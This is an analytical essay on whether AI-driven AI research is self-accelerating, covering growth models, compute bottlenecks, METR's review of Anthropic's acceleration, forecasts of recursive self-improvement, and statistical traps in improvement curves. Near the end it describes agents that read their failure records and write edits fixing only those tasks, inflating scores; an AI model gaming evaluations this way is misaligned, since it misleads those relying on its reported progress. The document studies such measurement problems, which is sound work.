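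$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The term $a$ is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives the development process, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If we measure capability by the logarithm of $A$ and the whole gain survives ($\chi = 1$), the number is $\lambda/\beta$, which is 0.75 in the slowing case above and 1.5 in the accelerating one.

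A loop loses gains when AI-generated ideas fail evaluation, when a company can't run them safely, or when they never make it into the next model. If half the gain were lost in these ways, the accelerating loop's number would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the loop would slow down. A company can keep many people in the process and lose very little of the gain if those people check and adopt the AI's work efficiently.

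In the paper's basic model, a larger budget speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is poor evidence that a loop has passed the threshold. A loop just above the threshold would also look ordinary at first, because small gains take time to compound. Each improvement has to go through a whole development cycle before it raises research productivity. With a reproduction number of 1.5, an improvement can't grow more than 1.5-fold per cycle, however much research the company does in the meantime.

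The number $\chi a/\sigma$ can also fall as research uses up its opportunities. In one version of the model, capability $x$ runs from 0 today to a frontier at 1, and the difficulty $\sigma$ equals $2/(1-x)$. If the surviving gain $\chi a$ were 5, the number would start at 2.5, drop to 1 at 60 per cent of the way to the frontier, and reach 0.5 at 80 per cent. Self-amplification would end at the 60 per cent point, but progress would continue well beyond it. The frontier is specific to one research approach, and a new architecture could move it. These values are illustrative, as are the paper's, and the paper doesn't estimate where AI research stands now.

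Several companies can also pass the threshold of 1 together when none of them would alone. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements in that company's research and 0.4 in the other's, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 further improvements across the two companies. A company that finds its own loop is below 1 therefore can't conclude from this that the industry's is too.

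### Chips for experiments

AIs that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If the supply of chips doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers, they will spend more of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much the compute shortage matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If effort is the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute, and compute is fixed, doubling labour raises effort by only 41 per cent. The effective $\lambda$ in the accelerating case then falls from 0.9 to 0.45, below its $\beta$ of 0.6, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last and the explosion disappears. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both labour and compute,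 extra AI labour would add nothing once all the compute was in use. But if cleverer researchers could manage with far fewer experiments, the shortage would hardly matter.

Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to try to estimate how easily one can replace the other in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. Efficiency gains let researchers do more with existing chips if discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones, but not if researchers have to test everything at full scale.

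Training compute may itself be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, by a factor of about 2.5 a year compared with 1.5. Some new algorithms may therefore help little without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected to have the chips. A company with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find different methods.

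### Tasks that AI can't yet do

If AI did 90 per cent of the work of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. If AI did 99 per cent, it would go 100 times faster. Estimates of the speedup therefore depend heavily on the last few tasks left to people, and a model that holds the automated share constant will underestimate the speedup if AI keeps taking over more of them.

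The same arithmetic applies within a training run. Suppose two processes each use half the compute, and AI can speed up only one of them. Doubling that one's efficiency makes the whole run 1.33 times as efficient, and doubling it again brings the total to 1.6, but the total can never pass 2. Some components also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips achieves 50 per cent of its possible speed, that speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such effects to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at and then slows.

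A spurt could also be limited to skills that are easy to check. AI might become much better at optimising training code without becoming much better at medicine or management, so algorithmic progress would accelerate with little effect on the economy.

More capable AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop, so the total feedback can exceed 1 even if better algorithms alone aren't enough. The economic loops are slower because a data centre needs planning permission and a power supply, while a company can change its code in an afternoon. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

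### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The second term is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

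For the first term, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes the return to research 1. For the third term, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI, which implies that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. The loop sustains itself if those 7 points triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point in the model's logarithmic units.

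The second term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. If that figure is right, the productivity gain is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

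This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. In other estimates they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all of model development, and technical workers in a survey reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the product of the three terms for different combinations of values, with research effort always growing threefold a year.

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 10 times a year |
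|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable pair of estimates gives a loop strength above 1, and that result depends on treating a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. If staff accounted for a third of both research spending and results, quadrupling their productivity would multiply total research effort by only 1.6. With efficiency tripling each year, the loop's strength would then be 0.19.

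However, the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtfully useful to central to the work. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, the evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, also doesn't rule out a substantial acceleration. It identifies the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

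### Naam's estimate and its axes

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, was more sceptical in a September 2026 guest essay for the blog Noahpinion. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. If he measures strength as Cunningham and colleagues do, his estimate puts the loop's strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Their equation gives about the same range if AI has multiplied research effort by 1.4 to 1.6 since early 2025, so the two estimates could differ mainly in their assumptions about how much AI has increased research effort so far.

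Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed real research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was also roughly 15 minutes, and the July 2026 figure was no higher than the average for the year so far. Naam extrapolates from METR's tests of coding ability to a task length of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, which would be 16 times the length in OpenAI's data.

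Part of this gap reflects different tasks, as Naam acknowledges, and part may come from measuring task length at 80 per cent success. If success falls by 3 points each time a task doubles in length, a model that is 3 points more reliable at every length reaches 80 per cent success on tasks twice as long. Small differences in reliability or marking could then produce a large gap. The lack of growth is harder to explain away, although OpenAI's researchers may have given the models messier tasks as they came to trust them.

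Unaided success also doesn't measure the effect of AI on research output, which is the quantity used in the growth equation. A model that needs one correction an hour fails Naam's test on most long tasks but could still save a researcher most of the day. However, it would not support a fully automated loop, the case Naam is mainly concerned with.

He also argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step but, as with chess ratings, whether returns appear to diminish can depend on the scale. ECI rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, so its graph is a straight line if compute is on a logarithmic scale and a flattening curve if compute is on a linear one. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of ECI, which makes the same data curve steeply upwards. The condition above can settle whether the loop sustains itself, which these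 charts cannot, because stretching the capability scale raises one of the condition's terms and lowers another by the same factor, leaving the product unchanged.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In the growth equation, a company can keep adding AI labour. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubts this because people can direct only so many agents. He argues that three or four make a researcher much more productive, but few people could make good use of 30 or 40. An AI manager might direct the agents instead, but Lambert expects it to have the same trouble. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, so adding more of them mostly brings repetition, which corresponds to a low $\lambda$ in the equation.

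Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) makes a similar argument from experiments with groups of agents. More agents solve many problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. The gains are much smaller than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. However, a research programme consists of many problems, and agents that can't solve a hard one together could still work on many easier ones separately. OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, is also widely attributed to a large group of agents.

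Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that comes closer to AI research. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which people had already worked hard. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, though a more capable model might find more improvements easy.

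Lambert also considers automated research too narrow, because over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging other skills. His last objection is political, because people will decide which multibillion-dollar experiments go ahead, however good the AI's proposals are.

Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress is hard to test because he doesn't give a scale. The frictions he describes are plausible and resemble what happened in the smaller loops, where harness agents ran out of proposals and gains on one score failed to carry over to others. But he doesn't estimate their size, which matters because a friction that halves the gain from each improvement stops a loop of strength 1.5 but not one of strength 3.

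### The case for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the most developed case for acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that once AI can do the work of AI companies' researchers, progress will be much faster than it is today. They also ask whether progress would keep accelerating without additional chips. Better AI does better research, but further improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first.

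Eth and Davidson compared how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They judge that software has probably improved faster. If so, each doubling of research labour has produced more than one doubling of efficiency. If AI did the research itself, each doubling of efficiency would then come sooner than the last.

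*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recounts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument about how good AI researchers could be. In about three years, AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving major open problems. Patel thinks AI research has the same features that made this possible, in that results are checkable, practice is plentiful and many advances come from persistently combining known ideas. He also calculates that an AI researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do 50 times as much work in a week.

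That figure supports a sudden jump more than a continuing acceleration. With $\lambda = 0.6$, fifty times the labour would make research about ten times faster if chips weren't a constraint. Whether research then kept getting faster would depend on $\lambda$ and $\beta$, as before. Patel's comparison with mathematics is strongest for work that a computer can check quickly, but a new way of training a large model may take weeks and many chips to test.

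Forethought's estimate has a similar weakness, because it measures research effort by the number of researchers, even though their compute was growing too. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the workforce doubles and experimental compute grows by a factor of 3.3. Crediting all the progress to the workforce gives a return to labour of 1.6. If labour and compute count equally, the return to both together is 1.2, and the return to labour alone is half that, or 0.6. A fully automated research loop running on its existing chips would accelerate if the return to labour were 1.6, but would slow down from the start if it were 0.6.

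The two sides therefore disagree about the return to AI research labour when the supply of chips is fixed, which is $\lambda/\beta$ with only labour counted in $\lambda$. Eth and Davidson think it is probably above 1, while Naam and Lambert expect extra labour to achieve much less. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose model the Noahpinion essay also describes, lean towards the sceptics because each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. Past data can't easily settle this because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue for testing it directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give similar teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute, possibly with AI agents as the labour, and compare how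 much progress each team makes.

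## What has been observed inside AI companies and what forecasters expect

Only an AI company can run the experiments that Ho, Whitfill and Cunningham propose. Until one does, the best evidence about a research loop comes from observing it. In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders from METR examine its research from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code statistics and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

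METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It finds any clear acceleration surprising, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute would normally hold progress back.

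### The index behind the estimate

Most of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and assumes that the model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, so researchers can compare a chatbot from 2023 with an agent from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

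AECI has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate this ratio. For example, growth of 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since would give a ratio of 1.9, but if normal growth were 13 points a year, the speed-up relative to normal would be only about 1.5 times.

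The estimate also depends on the choice of models and benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version was still close to two. METR offers two possible explanations for the smaller figure. Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, or Anthropic may have been catching up with those rivals, in which case it could double its own pace without moving the frontier any faster.

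Epoch AI's public index, which tracks the best model from any company, shows little acceleration over the same period. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimate for the period since September 2024 is 14 points a year. But the index leaves out important models that companies haven't released.

### A steeper line or one big jump

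The philosopher Toby Ord reads Anthropic's scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the made-up figures above, 5 of the year's 19 points would come from the jump and 14 from everything else. The following year would add another 19 points if the line has become steeper, but only 14 if Ord is right and there is no other unusually large run.

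METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't quite answer Ord, because compute can grow at the same average rate as before but in large steps. However, subtracting a jump from the later period is fair only if the earlier period had no jumps.

The unreleased models are better evidence that Mythos was not a single jump. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, after Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. If Mythos had been a single jump, the later models should have fallen below the steep trend line and lowered the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, makes this point but concedes that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos reasonably well.

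Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility, when discussing Mythos Preview, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks. This would make its own index rise faster than an independent evaluation of the same models, which would be overfitting at the level of a whole company. The three models that best support the acceleration are the hardest to check because outsiders can't use them.

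### Tasks with clear answers

AECI mainly measures tasks that a program or an answer key can grade. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote to fix bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

That result is a reason to infer less ability from a score, but it is little evidence about acceleration. If half of the passing changes were unusable every year, useful output would grow as fast as the score. AECI exaggerates the speed-up only if the gap between tests and real work is widening. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models can complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. He has no comparable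 data for Anthropic because the company hasn't published any.

METR says its estimate could also be too low, because the index has understated real-world effects in the past. For example, AI's scores on maths benchmarks haven't accelerated much, although AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. But METR also lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as a reason the estimate may be too high.

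### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes its research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The argument for crediting AI rests partly on ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted. The line also bends at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This evidence is weakened by METR's view that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the bend appears. Anthropic's researchers also credit AI with the change.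 One told METR that the company finds promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude".

None of this evidence comes from a swap test. METR could not take Claude away from half of Anthropic's teams and compare their progress with that of the other half, so the 80 per cent figure is a judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A straight line with one bend means the company sped up once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep bending the line upwards. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and says it may have given them too little weight, but a year of data is a short period for detecting a second bend.

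METR looked for anything that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. METR is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so economists who expect experimental compute to be the constraint can't see why METR found no evidence of a bottleneck there.

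### What Anthropic kept back

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

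In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That risk is real, but as he also said, the secrecy protects Anthropic commercially.

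Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that critics of the benchmark trend are attacking the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, which its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine. A reader who trusts METR therefore has reason to believe in the doubling more strongly than the public data justify, but little more reason to accept any particular explanation of it.

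### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of capability progress relative to baseline. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling individual researchers' productivity isn't enough to meet the threshold.

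Over four months, Anthropic and METR published figures that seem to conflict. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version of the August report, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure for Haiku 5.5.

| Document | Date | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, public version | August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's risk report, private version | August 2026 | Central estimate just below 2 times |
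| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times, no sustained doubling |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | By early November 2026 | 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment | 5 November 2026 | 1.9 times |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | 9 November 2026 | Model not considered to have met the threshold |
| Anthropic's amended prospectus | 10 November 2026 | Threshold met |

The numbers are compatible, since METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes every figure in the table. The estimates rose partly because each later one could include newer models. METR calculated from the private August figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both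 organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

In the last two rows, the Mythos 5.2 system card covers one model, while the prospectus covers Anthropic's overall rate of progress. Anthropic called its assessment in the system card uncertain. For the rate of progress, the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic based its determination on future models and its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

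There is good reason to let a determination rest on expectations, because the research that changes a benchmark trend is already over by the time the change shows, and Anthropic has admitted that in the past it recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. But such a determination is a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination by 12 November.

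### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, which could be inflated if those models overrate Claude's work.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.6, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead. This fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions are still small, though there are signs that they will soon matter more.

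### Twelve times as productive

Staff give much larger figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported about half that.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and because a gain for one employee isn't the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) made similar objections in its May review of an earlier risk report. The survey behind that report had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that may have affected the answers, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

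Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how large even a fourfold gain would be if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one with no AI in which every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

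The employees may have been thinking mostly of the tasks they give to the model. Suppose those tasks used to take half of a researcher's time and now go 12 times as fast, while the rest of the work goes no faster. The researcher finishes everything in 54 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.85, but could honestly answer 12 when thinking only of the tasks given to the model.

Counting code is more objective, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. For instance, if output is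 a product of several inputs and code has an exponent of one-third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The result depends heavily on that exponent, and with an exponent of one-sixth the gain is only 41 per cent.

### Two research projects left to the agents

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents work without human guidance on two questions from researchers' unpublished work, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and a budget of $3,000 for model use. They managed the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the original researchers rejected both papers. One recurring fault was that the agents did not abandon dead ends.

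Two failures are weak evidence of how often such projects fail. If agents succeeded on half of all research questions, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time, and even with a success rate of 77 per cent, both would fail about one time in 19. But the cases can reveal a weakness. An agent that can't tell when to give up will spend a larger budget on the same bad idea, much as the harness agents kept editing code around a missing capability.

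The study is also consistent with the doubling at Anthropic. A researcher who notices on the first afternoon that an idea has failed can redirect an agent that would have pursued it for six days. So the agent can save a lot of engineering time in a company where people choose the directions, even though it produces an unacceptable paper when left alone. In a loop without people, the agent must also acquire the researcher's judgement, and the doubling is poor evidence that it has.

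### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts of AI research automation differ in which event they predict, and many come from people who work on AI or its risks.

| Date | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Thomas Kwa, METR | AI automates 99 per cent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | Recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 | 60 per cent |
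| November 2026 | Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| November 2026 | Benjamin Todd | Near-full automation of that research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| November 2026 | Buck Shlegeris | AI companies build superintelligence within a year | About one in three |

Kwa's date comes from an eight-parameter model that simplifies one by the AI Futures Project. Clark posted his forecast on 4 May, according to Futunn. It is about an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement, so a company that kept doubling its pace with people in charge would not fulfil it.

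Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on AI-led research, and the result depends on the shape of the curve. If the AI-led share was 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, a straight line through those points reaches 95 per cent around the start of 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches it in March 2027. Both dates depend on the last tasks being no harder to automate than the first, and the agents' trouble with dead ends is some reason to doubt this.

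METR's report changed several forecasters' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report moved him a lot towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris's estimate was also a response to the report, so the two men's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, and the evidence they shared was partly redacted.

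*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has the pace of research doubling in early 2027. METR's estimate would place Anthropic a few months ahead of that scenario, while Naam's data from OpenAI place progress on real research tasks well behind it. A forecaster can therefore defend either view, depending on which company and measure they choose.

An earlier survey, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, was a pilot study of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). METR suggested in the introduction that AI agents might match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends continued. Under Todd's extrapolation, something similar would happen in about a year.

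None of the forecasts in the table gives a probability that the loop will stall. Shlegeris's one-in-three estimate leaves a two-thirds chance of other outcomes, including a plateau, steady progress that takes longer than a year, and a decision by companies or governments to slow down. These outcomes would look very different from inside a company, so a survey with a separate question about each would be more useful here than another forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

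A deliberate slowdown is now a practical possibility. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Three internal models finished training between July and October, so two weeks is a sizeable part of the gap between generations. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the newer model's advantage.

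Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The same lack of access makes a stall harder to recognise. If Anthropic's public models improve more slowly in 2027, outsiders will need internal data to tell whether the research loop has hit a limit or the company has held it back.

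## Why a score can rise or stall when the system does not

An improvement curve plots scores, which only estimate ability, so even someone with full access to a company's records could misread them. The curve can rise because of luck or a faulty judge when the system hasn't changed, and it can flatten while the system is still improving if its scores have already reached the test's maximum.

### Keeping the luckiest score

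Suppose a harness loop tests 99 edits to an agent and keeps each edit that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues prove in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that even if none of the edits makes any difference, the loop accepts about 4.2 of them on average, provided the random errors in the scores are independent and equally large.

The first edit competes only with the original agent, and since neither is better, it wins half the time. The loop accepts the second edit only if it has the highest of three scores, which happens a third of the time, and accepts the 99th only if it has the highest of 100. Leaving ties aside, the expected number of accepted edits is

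$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The reported gain is the difference between the highest of the 100 scores and the original agent's score. If the errors are normally distributed, this gain averages 2.51 standard errors. On a test of 200 tasks, an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the false gain averages 8.9 points. The agent seems to have improved from 50 to 59 per cent, but an audit on fresh tasks would show no gain on average.

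| Useless edits tested | Edits accepted, average | False gain, average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 5.4 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 8.9 points |
| 999 | 6.5 | 11.5 points |

The false curve rises quickly and then flattens, so a researcher could easily mistake it for the curve of a loop that worked well at first and is now approaching a plateau.

The assumption of independent errors is usually wrong, because edited versions of one agent are tested on the same 200 tasks and mostly pass and fail the same ones. Two unrelated agents that each solve half the tasks would get different results on about 100 of them. If any two versions of the agent differ on only 25, the false gain falls by about half, to 4.4 points. If all the versions pass the same tasks, no edit beats the original, and the loop accepts nothing.

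A real loop can overstate its progress by more than this, because an agent that reads the records of its failures can write an edit that fixes only those tasks. Such an edit raises the score far more reliably than luck does. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point, not an upper limit on the false gain.

### How much luck real searches keep

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records a search in enough detail to measure the effect. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents spent 104 hours training Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model with 4 billion weights, on six kinds of task. The best single score on the development tests rose from 16.1 to 66.9. From the second day, the agents retested 23 of their best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If the first score were equally likely to be above or below that average, a split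 this lopsided would happen about once in 400 times.

The first score was only 0.4 points too high on average, though, and 1.1 points at most. An error of this size is trivial next to a gain of 50 points, but it matters more near the end of the run, when the last stage of training raised the score from 65.5 to 66.1.

Retesting reveals only part of the luck, because the later evaluations used the same questions. The Athanor team therefore kept a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about. Averaged over repeated evaluations, the final model gained 50.0 points on the development tests and 38.0 on the hidden ones. The hidden tests were harder, which explains most of the difference. The model's own developer had trained a version to follow instructions, and it scored 50.3 points above the raw model on the development tests and 39.3 above it on the hidden ones. The agents closed 99 per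 cent of the gap between the raw model and the developer's version on the development tests and 97 per cent on the hidden ones, so nearly all of their progress was real.

In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents chose training data for a model, with a separate search for each of six benchmarks. Of the 23 searches that continued past their best score, 18 (78 per cent) ended lower and five tied it. Luck alone could explain these drops. No search could have ended above its own best score, and even if every attempt had been equally good, chance differences in scores would have made almost all of these searches end lower. Each attempt also started from the same raw model, so damage couldn't build up from one attempt to the next.

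Meng and colleagues also report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 searches, or 58 per cent. This isn't evidence of learning either, because a typical search had four or five attempts, and if all were equally good, a later one would score highest 75 to 80 per cent of the time, or somewhat less often with ties. But some individual gains are far too large to be luck. One agent stayed below 15 per cent on a set of competition maths problems for eight attempts and then reached 55 per cent.

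When Meng and colleagues retested the chosen models on three of the benchmarks, the scores moved by an average of 3.9 points, and one fell from 64 to 52 per cent. The retest used the same tasks in fresh environments, so it could detect scores inflated by luck but not scores inflated by adaptation to those tasks.

### Reusing a test without wearing it out

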